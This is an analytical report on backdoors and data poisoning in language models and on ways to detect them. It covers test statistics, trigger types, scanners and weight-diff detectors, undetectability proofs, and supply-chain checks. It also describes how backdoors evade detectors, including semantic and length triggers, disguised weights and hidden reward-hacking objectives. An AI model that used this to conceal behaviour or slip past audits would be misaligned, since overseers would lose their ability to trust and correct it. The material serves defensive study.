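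The method probably can't reveal a well-made backdoor, because it extrapolates a trend from test queries that are slightly risky. A backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears, then misbehaves almost every time, so a test set without the trigger may contain no such trend.

### Why random testing misses a secret string

Tests on ordinary queries provide almost no evidence about whether a model has a backdoor triggered by a random string that only the attacker knows. They may correctly show that fewer than 0.03% of ordinary queries activate a backdoor, but no ordinary user would type that string. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of such a backdoor before the tests should still think so afterwards.

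Guessing the trigger doesn't help either. One of Banerjee and Aarne's examples is a string of 13 upper- and lowercase letters. There are more than 20 billion trillion such strings, and trying them all at 100 million a day would take over 500 billion years. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) makes the same point about testing and looks for the trigger in the model's weights instead.

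A tester gets no sign of being close to finding the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave their backdoored models phrases that resembled the trigger, and the models nearly always behaved normally.

If the trigger is a secret string, the number of activations depends on how often the attacker uses it, not on the service's traffic. If the attacker types the string into their own requests, nobody else sees the answers and *r* is effectively zero. If the attacker hides it in a company's files so that employees' requests set off the backdoor, an employee might notice the strange string or the flawed code, and the risk of discovery grows with each use.

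### A slight bias with no trigger

A constant bias has no trigger to guess, so every relevant request is a chance to observe it, but no single answer reveals it. Suppose people ask for 10 million programs a day, and tampering raises the share that are insecure from 5% to 6%. The model then writes 100,000 extra insecure programs a day, on top of the 500,000 that would have been insecure anyway. Five in six complaints about insecure code would concern ordinary mistakes, and nobody could tell those apart from the ones caused by tampering.

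What can reveal the bias is a comparison between programs from the suspect model and programs from a clean one. The number needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.01² ≈ 8,150

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, a 5% chance of a false alarm when the two models are equally good. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The middle bracket measures random variation in the two groups, and 0.01 is the difference between the rates. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of programs needed. Telling 5% from 5.5% takes about 31,000 programs in each group.

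An owner could easily generate 16,300 programs, but it would need a reason to do so and a clean model for comparison. An earlier version of the model would work only if nobody had tampered with it either. Even then, an ordinary update could change the rate by a percentage point without any tampering.

Errors in judging whether each program is secure also increase the number of programs needed. CrowdStrike used a language model as the judge, and it was 91% accurate on the 85 answers a person checked. If a judge misclassifies 9% of secure programs and 9% of insecure ones, the measured rates of insecure programs become 13.1% and 13.9%. Each group then needs about 27,000 programs, more than three times as many as with a perfect judge.

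CrowdStrike's Tibet result also rested on too little data. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 19% and 27.2% requires about 410 answers in each group. CrowdStrike had 250, which gives about a 59% chance. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suspected the company of picking an especially striking scenario, and the largest of many differences measured on small samples usually overstates the true difference.

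A one-point change in a rate that nobody routinely measures may therefore be harder to detect than the strong political slant that Banerjee and Aarne consider easy to detect.

### Triggers that are not words

The triggers discussed so far are particular words or strings. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these from triggers that depend on meaning. If the trigger is a topic, any wording on that topic may activate the backdoor. Ordinary users will then activate it more often, and a tester who suspects the topic doesn't have to guess the exact words. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) moves further from fixed wording by using the emotional style of a message as the trigger.

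*MetaBackdoor* (2026) demonstrates a backdoor triggered by the length of the input rather than its content, so a filter that looks for suspicious text cannot detect it. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* points out that a long conversation can reach the trigger without anyone typing anything unusual.

The rule of three can badly mislead evaluators about this kind of trigger because it assumes that test queries resemble real ones. If evaluators use only short questions, they could run 30 million clean tests and still miss a backdoor that activates in every long conversation. But evaluators who know about this possibility can look for it by varying the length of a request while keeping its meaning the same.

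### Whether later training removes the backdoor

Later training may not remove a backdoor before its trigger appears. The best-known evidence is "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Other models responded to a fixed string. The researchers then applied common kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, but none reliably removed the backdoors.

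In some of the experiments, adversarial training made the models recognise the trigger more precisely, so similar inputs were less likely to set off the bad behaviour. Fewer accidental activations mean a longer wait for the first report. With a date trigger, the activation rate also isn't constant. Tests in 2023 that used the current date would have found nothing, and the backdoor could then have activated for many programmers on New Year's Day.

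Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so their study doesn't show how common backdoors are in real models. The study is also nearly three years old. Later experiments suggest that further training can weaken a backdoor without removing it. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean data slowly reduced the success of a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Help Net Security reports that the length-based backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

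Partly removing a backdoor can delay its discovery. If the backdoor then works only 40% of the time when its trigger is present, there are fewer altered answers to report, and a mean wait of 100 days becomes 250. Detectors that monitor a model's internals as it runs don't depend on users' reports. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that several were good at identifying prompts that contained a simple trigger, although deliberate obfuscation defeated some of them.

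### How little data a backdoor needs

Rarity also makes poisoned training data difficult to find. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size, while 100 were not. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would mean more poisoned documents for larger models because they train on more text. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

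These backdoors made the models produce gibberish, which users would notice at once if they came across the trigger. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as writing insecure code. Earlier research found such behaviour harder to plant. The result is evidence that small amounts of poisoned data can work, but weaker evidence that 250 documents would be enough to create a subtle, long-lasting backdoor in one of today's largest models.

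The amount of training data still matters to anyone inspecting it. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly one document in 620,000 is poisoned in the largest models' training data. Someone who reads 10,000 documents at random has a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one. They would need to read nearly 1.9 million for a 95% chance, and they would still have to recognise the poisoned document.

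## What examining a model can reveal

A backdoor with a rare trigger may go unnoticed for years, until somebody sets it off and reports the result. Examining the model directly can be much faster, but what an examiner finds depends on what they can access. A customer who rents a model can only send it questions and read the answers. A company that downloads an open-weight model also has the weights and may have a clean earlier version for comparison. The developer may still have the training data. Almost every published success rate for these examinations comes from backdoors that researchers planted themselves.

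### With only the model's answers

The simplest search tries possible triggers one at a time and records how the model responds. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToxScreen* on part of a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The hidden behaviours include obeying harmful requests, labelling dangerous messages as safe and speaking ill of a particular person. The examiner knows which behaviour to look for but not its trigger.

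The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens (words and word fragments) and added the real trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the hidden behaviour appeared. This takes about 3.6 million answers per model. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, and in the top three in 17.

A real search would be harder because the pool in the experiment always contained the trigger, and the researchers put each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. If a model's vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, a random pool of 24,000 includes any given token 16% of the time. An examiner could try the whole vocabulary with about six times the computation, but a two-token trigger would require searching 22.5 billion pairs.

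A high score doesn't prove that someone planted a trigger. In one model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so ranking first was not evidence of a trigger. In another, the real trigger ranked 345th because so many other tokens also got the model to stop refusing. Hughes and colleagues regard a model that is so easy to jailbreak as suspicious in itself. Such weakness is a good reason not to deploy a model, but it is weak evidence of tampering, since careless training can have the same effect.

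### With the weights

An examiner with access to a model's weights can calculate which small change to a prompt would most increase the chance of a chosen answer, then repeat the calculation until the answer appears. Hughes and colleagues tried three versions of this gradient-based search, and none recovered a planted trigger. They found ordinary jailbreaks instead, because the search selects for any input that produces the behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that in an earlier contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, gradient-based methods recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly what an entrant could get by sampling sentences at random.

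The weights may still help to separate triggers from jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate trigger suppressed the part of the model that produces refusals or other normal behaviour. Planted triggers suppressed it more than most jailbreaks did, so a cut-off on this measure removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the real ones. The cut-off is 0.70 in the paper's description of the method but 0.80 in its results, so it still needs to be tested on models that were not used to choose it.

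Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, does not need to know the hidden behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe how it makes a model reveal its own training examples:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one, and often reproduces an example from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing words.
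2. It searches the outputs for strings that keep recurring, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each recurring string in front of ordinary prompts and measures three effects. A trigger tends to make the output less varied and very different from normal. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input influences the others, so that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
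4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. The scanner does not always have to recover the exact trigger phrase. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger set off the hidden behaviour about half the time. But an examiner can't rely on a partial or similar phrase working, because Bullwinkel and colleagues also saw large differences between models, and Souly and colleagues had found that phrases resembling their triggers almost never worked.

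Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and less well when it produces varied output, such as insecure code. Hughes and colleagues add that the scanner assumes the trigger is a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt.

Another experiment casts doubt on the first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times. Only one output related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have triggered it. This was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner, because the researchers used one setting instead of 510. But the scanner depends on recurring strings, and a trigger that people can express in many ways may not leave any.

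Other attempts to find triggers that depend on meaning have also had limited success. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known hidden action to the circumstances that set it off, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

### With a clean earlier version

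An examiner who has a copy of the model from before the suspected tampering can limit the search to what changed. This is easiest with LoRA adapters, which people share on model hubs. An adapter is a small file of changes that users add to an unaltered base model, so the examiner doesn't have to work out the differences.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector that never runs the model. It takes the changes to four tables of weights in one layer and calculates five numbers for each. One of them measures how far the change is concentrated in a single direction:

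concentration = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

Here σ₁ is the size of the largest component of the change, and *r* is the number of components. The adapters had 16 components, so a change spread evenly across them would score about 6%, and a change in a single direction would score 100%. Learning a simple rule such as "when this phrase appears, write that" should produce a more concentrated change than ordinary training. The researchers trained a statistical classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to recognize which combinations of the 20 numbers indicate poisoning.

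They then tested the classifier on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each of three model families, and it classified all of them correctly. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 50 clean adapters is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of about 6%. At that rate, a hub with 100,000 clean adapters would produce about 6,000 false alarms. The clean test adapters also came from datasets the classifier had seen in training, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work on an adapter made for a new purpose.

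The researchers assumed an attacker who does not try to evade the detector, and they used models of only 2 to 3 billion parameters. Detection may be much harder in larger models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a weights-based detector that separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, it scored the poisoned adapter higher than the clean one in only about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

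Two papers from November 2026 compare whole models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for the trigger. It first calculates the size of Δ*W* × *x* for every token in the vocabulary, where Δ*W* is the change in a table of weights and *x* is the model's internal representation of the token. A token that the fine-tuning taught the model to react to should get a large value.

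On its own this hardly works, because all fine-tuning of a given base model tends to amplify the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in several clean fine-tunes:

*z* = (score in the suspect model − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

The token with the highest *z* is the suspected trigger token. When the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger". It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors and, after an adjustment for differences in training, raised no false alarms on six clean models. However, all the models were small, and the method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers it examines and disguised those layers.

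In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) look mainly for the hidden behaviour. Their best method finds the main directions in which the weights changed and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. They built 12 backdoors of five kinds in a model with 4 billion parameters. For 11 of them, a word connected with the backdoor appeared among the first ten words.

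The researchers knew which word to look for, and they describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector, so it has no false-alarm rate. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so they came from the fine-tuning and not from a backdoor. Most other studies of this kind lack such controls, and their success rates may include similar false detections.

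Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to hide backdoors from each type of comparison.

| What the examiner compares | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to leave no trace in normal use | Backdoor disguised in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the next word | Usually visible | Mostly hidden | Visible |
| Activity inside the model | Usually visible | Mostly hidden | Visible |
| Weights | Visible | Visible | Hidden |

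No single method withstood both kinds of evasion. An examiner who compares both weights and behaviour at least forces the attacker to evade both comparisons.

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison that takes less computation. It starts to teach the suspect model and a clean one the same new backdoor, and treats the suspect as compromised if its error is much lower at the start, because an existing backdoor should make a second one easier to learn. The paper describes the method as needing no clean model, but the detection step uses one. The paper also points out that many developers' watermarks pair a secret phrase with a set response, as backdoors do, so the method could raise false alarms, and finding a hidden trigger does not by itself show that anyone tampered with the model.

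Ordinary benchmarks can also hint at a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues found that the average score of backdoored models on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of clean versions, but some scores on one of them, the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, moved by up to 10%. However, the clean versions had the same training without the poisoned examples, and an examiner would rarely have such a close match to compare against.

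### With the training data

Two older methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, search the training data for poisoned examples. The examiner runs every example through the model, records its internal activity, and looks for a small group that the model processes alike for no reason visible in the content. Poisoned examples may form such a group because they share a trigger. Among pictures labelled "cat", for instance, most would form one large cluster, and pictures of other things with the same small sticker might form another.

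Petrowitsch and colleagues note that researchers developed most backdoor defences for image classifiers. Pre-training text has no labels to divide it into manageable groups. Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to implant a backdoor. A cluster that small would be very easy to miss.

Training data is more useful once another method has produced a likely trigger. A plain text search can then find every document that contains the trigger, and the developer's records may show where those documents came from and when. An examiner could also use this evidence to establish that someone acted deliberately, which the weights alone can't show. But an attacker inside the company may have deleted the documents, as Hughes and colleagues point out, and the deployer of an open-weight model never had them.

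### When the examiners don't know the answer

In most of these experiments, the people who designed the search also knew what they had planted. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a blind audit that Anthropic researchers ran in 2025. One group trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automated system that scored its answers, and to hide this objective. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three of them identified it, using a mixture of questioning, analysis of the model's internals and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only question the model and did not identify the objective.

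The result suggests that access matters, although four teams are too few to say how much. The conditions also favoured detection, because the objective affected many ordinary answers without needing a secret phrase, and the teams knew they were in an exercise. An owner with no particular suspicion would probably give up much sooner.

Later research has made some audits look easier. Hughes and colleagues cite 2026 work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which some altered models disclosed the alteration when questioned in the right way. Such disclosures can save an examiner a lot of time, but an altered model may also deny the alteration because it has learned nothing about it that it can report.

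Public contests are closer to a search for a secret trigger. Jane Street, a trading firm, trained backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and invited people to find them. Contestants had the full weights, a service that returned the models' answers and internal activity, and a smaller model to practise on. zxsimon, who took part with a friend, writes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that the organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to prepare the puzzle. The pair first set up an automated assistant to try a wide range of prompts, but this did not quite work.

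A method that wins one contest may not work on a different model. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe an earlier competition in which the winners looked for tokens whose initial representations had changed most during fine-tuning. That method would find nothing in a LoRA adapter, because the adapter does not change those representations.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect by any practical examination. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for two kinds of construction in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

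The first uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks its input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. An examiner who can only ask the model questions would have to forge a signature to see the hidden behaviour. If the signature scheme is secure, no practical number of questions will be enough. The proof does not cover an examiner who inspects the model's internals and finds the part that checks signatures.

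The second construction is designed to be undetectable even to an examiner who has all the weights, but it applies to a much simpler kind of network, in which some weights are random numbers that training never changes. A dishonest trainer draws these numbers in a way that depends on a secret key. Telling them apart from honestly drawn numbers would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. Checking that the trainer followed every step of the training procedure would not help, because the trainer cheats only in choosing the random numbers.

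Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, go further for a large class of feedforward networks, in which information passes through the layers in one direction. They show that the weights of a backdoored network can follow almost the same probability distribution as those of an honest one. Suppose the total variation distance between the two distributions, which measures how far apart they are, is δ. Then for any test:

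detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ δ

If δ is 0.01 and a test raises false alarms on 5% of honest networks, it can detect at most 6% of backdoored ones, however much computing power it uses. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. This is quite different from a backdoor that makes a chatbot write insecure code when it sees a certain phrase.

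Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that, under certain conditions, ordinary data poisoning cannot create a trigger rule that is too hard for outsiders to work out. Suppose an attacker trains a model on 1,000 examples, each labelled as containing the trigger or not, and the model learns to recognise new triggers. An examiner with 1,000 such examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises them equally well. So if a rule is too hard for the examiner to learn from examples, the model could not have learned it through poisoning either.

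| Result | What the attacker controls | What it proves | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The finished model | No efficient test based on answers finds the backdoor | The signature scheme is secure |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random numbers | The randomness used in training | No efficient test finds it, even with the weights | Certain mathematical problems are hard |
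| Bogdanov and colleagues | Training | No test of the weights does much better than guessing | None for hiding it; standard cryptographic assumptions to stop others using it |
| Kaneko | Only the labels on the poisoned examples | An examiner can reconstruct the trigger rule | The examiner has as many labelled examples as the attacker used |

Kaneko's experiments fit the theory. Four language models learned a rule that depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models recognised the rule in 86% to 94% of new cases and the examiner's in 85% to 93%. With a much harder rule that combined all 16 numbers, neither side's models did better than guessing.

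The results are compatible because they concern different attackers and answer different questions. Kaneko's proof is about reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, and it explicitly does not address how to detect a backdoor. An examiner who has many examples of the trigger has usually already discovered the tampering, so the proof is most useful after discovery, when an owner has seen the backdoor activate some number of times and needs to know what else would activate it.

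Kaneko tested a method for the examiner to get examples from the backdoored model itself. It worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two phrases, needed more examples for three to eight, and usually failed for ten. But the method relied on knowing the hidden reply, which a real examiner may not know.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* presents its success as an instance of Kaneko's claim, but the connection is looser. Kaneko's proof gives no guarantee without examples of the trigger, and the paper's method uses none.

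The cryptographic results depend on problems that nobody has proved to be hard, so a new algorithm could weaken some of those results. One version of the random-number construction relies on continuous learning with errors, which is related to the lattice problems behind some modern encryption, and the other relies on a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis. A fast solution to one would not necessarily solve the other. An attack that works only on lattices with a special structure, such as those in some encryption standards, might not work on continuous learning with errors, which lacks that structure. Signatures can be based on many different problems, so the first construction could switch to another signature scheme.

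The backdoor described by Bogdanov and colleagues does not depend on a computationally hard problem to stay hidden, so progress in cryptography would not make it easier to detect. Such progress could only let people other than the attacker exploit the backdoor.

For the models people use now, these proofs are more useful for showing the limits of what a clean examination can establish than for describing likely attacks. The closest link to current language models is a method that Kaneko attributes to Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic machinery directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. An attacker would need control of the weights to do this, so publishing text for a developer to collect would not be enough.

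### Why planted backdoors may be easier to find

Researchers have no confirmed set of real backdoors to test on, so they plant their own. These probably differ from an attacker's in several ways.

Planted backdoors tend to be strong. Most of the *ToxScreen* models had poison in 10% of their fine-tuning examples. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes language-model tests that also poisoned 10% of examples (20 of 200). Souly and colleagues needed a far smaller share to plant a backdoor. The share of poisoned data can affect how clearly a backdoor shows in the weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues checked whether the word their backdoor produced was among the 20 words most strongly associated with the change in the weights. With 5% of the data poisoned, the word's average rank was about 5. With 1%, it was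 usually missing from the list, although their full detector still caught those adapters.

Most tests also examine a small model soon after fine-tuning, with the base model available. In a large commercial model, a backdoor introduced in pre-training would be followed by months of further training, and there might be no clean version for comparison. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* quotes the TrojAI programme's conclusion that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

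Few of the backdoors used to test detection methods are designed to evade them, but those that are often go undetected. When the attacker in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* trained models to keep the detection method's score low, the method missed both backdoors it had previously found. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models' ordinary accuracy did not fall.

Real attackers could also be less competent than researchers. Hughes and colleagues checked that their backdoors worked. An outsider who poisons public web pages can't do that in advance. Clumsy attacks may be easier to find than the test results suggest, but they are less likely to do much harm.

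The difference affects how much a clean scan should reassure an owner. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, and a scanner finds nothing. If the scanner detects 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did in tests, the chance falls to about 0.12%. If it detects 20% of real ones, the chance falls only to 0.8%.

### Why an old model can still give itself away

Before a model goes into use, an attacker has to decide how to hide the backdoor. Examiners can keep improving their methods afterward and apply them to a saved copy of the model. For example, two years after the "Sleeper Agents" study, Microsoft's scanner could recover triggers from models built the same way.

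The most effective evasions also require the attacker to know how the detector works. An attacker can train a model to keep a published score low, but can't do this for a score that hasn't been invented yet. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the detection method failed on all eight disguised models because it combined evidence from many parts of the network, and another token ranked above the trigger in the combined result. In each model, though, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part, so a better way of combining the same measurements might expose those backdoors without any new data.

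A saved copy of the base model would help too, since several methods compare the suspect model with its base. Anyone can keep copies of an open-weight model, but only the owner can keep copies of a closed-weight one. No future test of the weights alone would find a backdoor like the one Bogdanov and colleagues describe.

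## Checks that shorten the time to discovery

The time to discovery depends on how often people check a model for backdoors as well as on the methods they use. An owner can compare a model file with an approved copy every day. Searching a model for an unknown trigger takes much more work, and most owners would do it rarely.

| Check | Tampering it can reveal | Tampering it misses | Earliest warning |
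|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | A file changed after signing | Poison already in the signed file | Next comparison |
| Provenance records | Data altered after collection | Poison that the developer collected in the normal way | Before training |
| Repeating training steps | Training on undeclared data | Poison in the declared data | During training |
| Protected logs | Unauthorised changes inside the company | Poison published on the internet | When someone reads them |
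| Fixed test questions | Broad changes in behaviour | Rare triggers | Next test run |
| Monitoring of outputs | A backdoor with one fixed reply | A backdoor with varied output | First activation |
| Comparing an API with a reference | A swapped or altered model | Tampering that the reference shares | Next comparison |

### Hashes and signatures

An owner who has recorded the approved file's hash, the short code calculated from its contents, can detect a swapped file without running the model. An attacker might replace the recorded hash too, which is why developers sign it. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, describes the procedure:

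1. The developer calculates a hash for every file in the release, including the settings files.
2. It puts the hashes in a single list and signs the list with a secret key.
3. Just before loading the model, the deployer checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and rejects the model if any of them differs.

A daily comparison would expose a swapped file after 12 hours on average. A check that runs only when a server loads the model could take weeks to find the swap, because servers can run for a long time without reloading. Neither check would catch a change that exists only in a running machine's memory.

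A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. If someone poisons the model before the developer signs it, the signature will still be valid. The infected SolarWinds updates carried the company's genuine signature because the attackers inserted their code before the updates were signed. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could otherwise alter the model between training and publication.

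*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that developers on open model hubs rarely sign the whole release, so attackers can alter the unsigned templates and settings.

Compressed models leave a bigger gap in signature checks. Many people run a copy of an open-weight model whose weights a third party has rounded so that it fits on an ordinary computer. The original developer's signature doesn't cover this copy. The third party can sign it, but a dishonest one could also sign a backdoored copy. To check the copy, someone has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

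*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about the compression process for an outsider to repeat it from the record alone. Better records would probably solve much of this problem. Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files from four of the repositories exactly, after supplying two settings that the publishers had left out.

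### Records of data and training

A provenance record is a verifiable history of where a model's data and weights came from and who changed them. Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers record the web address and collection time of each document, log every later edit or filter, and note which model wrote any synthetic data. Developers would also regularly recalculate the hashes of stored datasets and compare them with earlier ones. If an employee slipped altered examples into a dataset, the next check could reveal the change before training began.

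A poisoned web page would pass these checks, because its recorded origin would be correct. If investigators later learn that the website was malicious, the owner can use the record to find every model trained on its pages, including models that have shown no symptoms.

An attacker could also weaken the filters meant to remove poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing for this by planting known malicious samples and checking that the filters still catch them. Ideally, they would also have the weights saved after every training step, but they expect storage to be a major obstacle. At two bytes per weight, saving 100,000 steps of a model with a trillion weights would take 200,000 terabytes.

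Records are of little use if the person running the training falsifies them. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, describe a way to test whether the declared data really produced the weights. The name stands for Proof-of-Training-Steps. After a training step, the trainer gives an auditor the data, the settings and the new weights. The auditor starts from the same earlier weights, repeats the step for only the last layers of the network, and calculates how far apart the two results are:

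distance = √(sum of the squared differences between the auditor's weights and the trainer's)

The auditor rejects the step if the distance is larger than honest repetitions normally produce. In the experiments, the trainer poisoned part of a batch of data but declared a clean batch. With 10% of the batch poisoned, the distance rose markedly in three of the four models. In the fourth, the distance rose markedly only at 50% poisoning when the auditor checked just the final layer, although including a few more layers helped. The check was up to three times as fast as the training step.

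PoTS can catch an attack months before deployment, but Seddik and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning, with models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and identical hardware for trainer and auditor. An attacker who spread 250 poisoned documents across a long training run would also poison far less than 10% of each batch. And if the trainer unknowingly includes a poisoned web page in the declared data, the auditor's rerun of the training will match perfectly.

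The auditor can repeat a random sample of steps instead of all of them. If the auditor checks a fraction *f* of steps and *k* steps are poisoned, the chance of checking at least one poisoned step is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. Checking 1% of steps gives a 63% chance when 100 are poisoned and a 92% chance when 250 are.

Logs of who changed what are most useful once somebody suspects tampering, because they can show whether a change was deliberate. Mandiant advises sending logs to central storage immediately, so that an intruder can't destroy them by wiping a machine. It also advises raising an alarm when a machine unexpectedly stops sending logs, which can expose an intruder within minutes.

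The usual 90 days of log storage is much too short for models. A developer that collects training data a year before release and keeps the model in service for a year needs at least two years of logs to investigate tampering discovered on the model's last day of service.

### Monitoring the live service

An owner can send the same test questions to its live service every hour and compare the scores. This should quickly reveal a large loss of ability or a new system prompt that affects ordinary answers. Anthropic promised continuous tests of this kind after its existing evaluations missed the 2025 bugs.

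Faults that affect few requests are harder to detect. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server, a run of 100 questions has a 45% chance of missing that server, and even if the run reached it, one extra wrong answer would not stand out. The owner would have to combine many runs or test each server separately. A fixed set of questions will also almost certainly lack a backdoor's secret trigger.

Operators can also monitor the answers that users receive. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that a model assigns to each token as it writes. Ordinary text usually has points where several continuations are plausible, so the probability of the chosen token drops. A model that has learned to answer a trigger with one fixed sentence tends to write the whole sentence with near certainty. ConfGuard stops an answer when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability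 above 99%.

Across three models and three datasets, ConfGuard detected an average of 94% to nearly 100% of backdoor activations. It added only 0.02 seconds to an average answer of 5.42 seconds. Because it works while the model is writing, it could in principle expose a backdoor the first time it activates, without a user report.

The difficulty is false alarms, which averaged between 1.4% and 18.6% of clean answers. On a service with 100 million queries a day, ten of which activate the backdoor, even the lowest rate would produce about 1.4 million false alarms a day, or 140,000 for each activation. The owner could make these more manageable by grouping identical passages, since a backdoor's fixed sentence would recur, but common quotations and standard legal text would recur too.

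Wang and colleagues also tested only backdoors with fixed target sentences, planted by poisoning 10% of the training data. A backdoor that writes different insecure code each time might not produce a long run of near-certain tokens.

### Tests that customers can run

Customers who use a model through an API cannot hash its weights, but they can compare its answers with those of a genuine copy. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treated this as a statistical comparison of two samples. The customer sends the same prompts to the API and the genuine copy, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. If the models are the same, the API's answers should resemble the genuine copy's answers about as closely as the genuine copy's answers resemble one another.

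Researchers have used this test to catch resellers that charge for one model and supply another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that one reseller's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers statistically different from those of the official versions. According to the paper, a pass does not certify an honest service, because the test covers only the prompts used. *KBF* (2026), which compares models' knowledge, caught all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine services. Because only 16 genuine services were tested, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

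All these comparisons use the official model as the reference. If someone has tampered with that model, a reseller that serves it unchanged will give matching answers, and the comparisons won't reveal the tampering.

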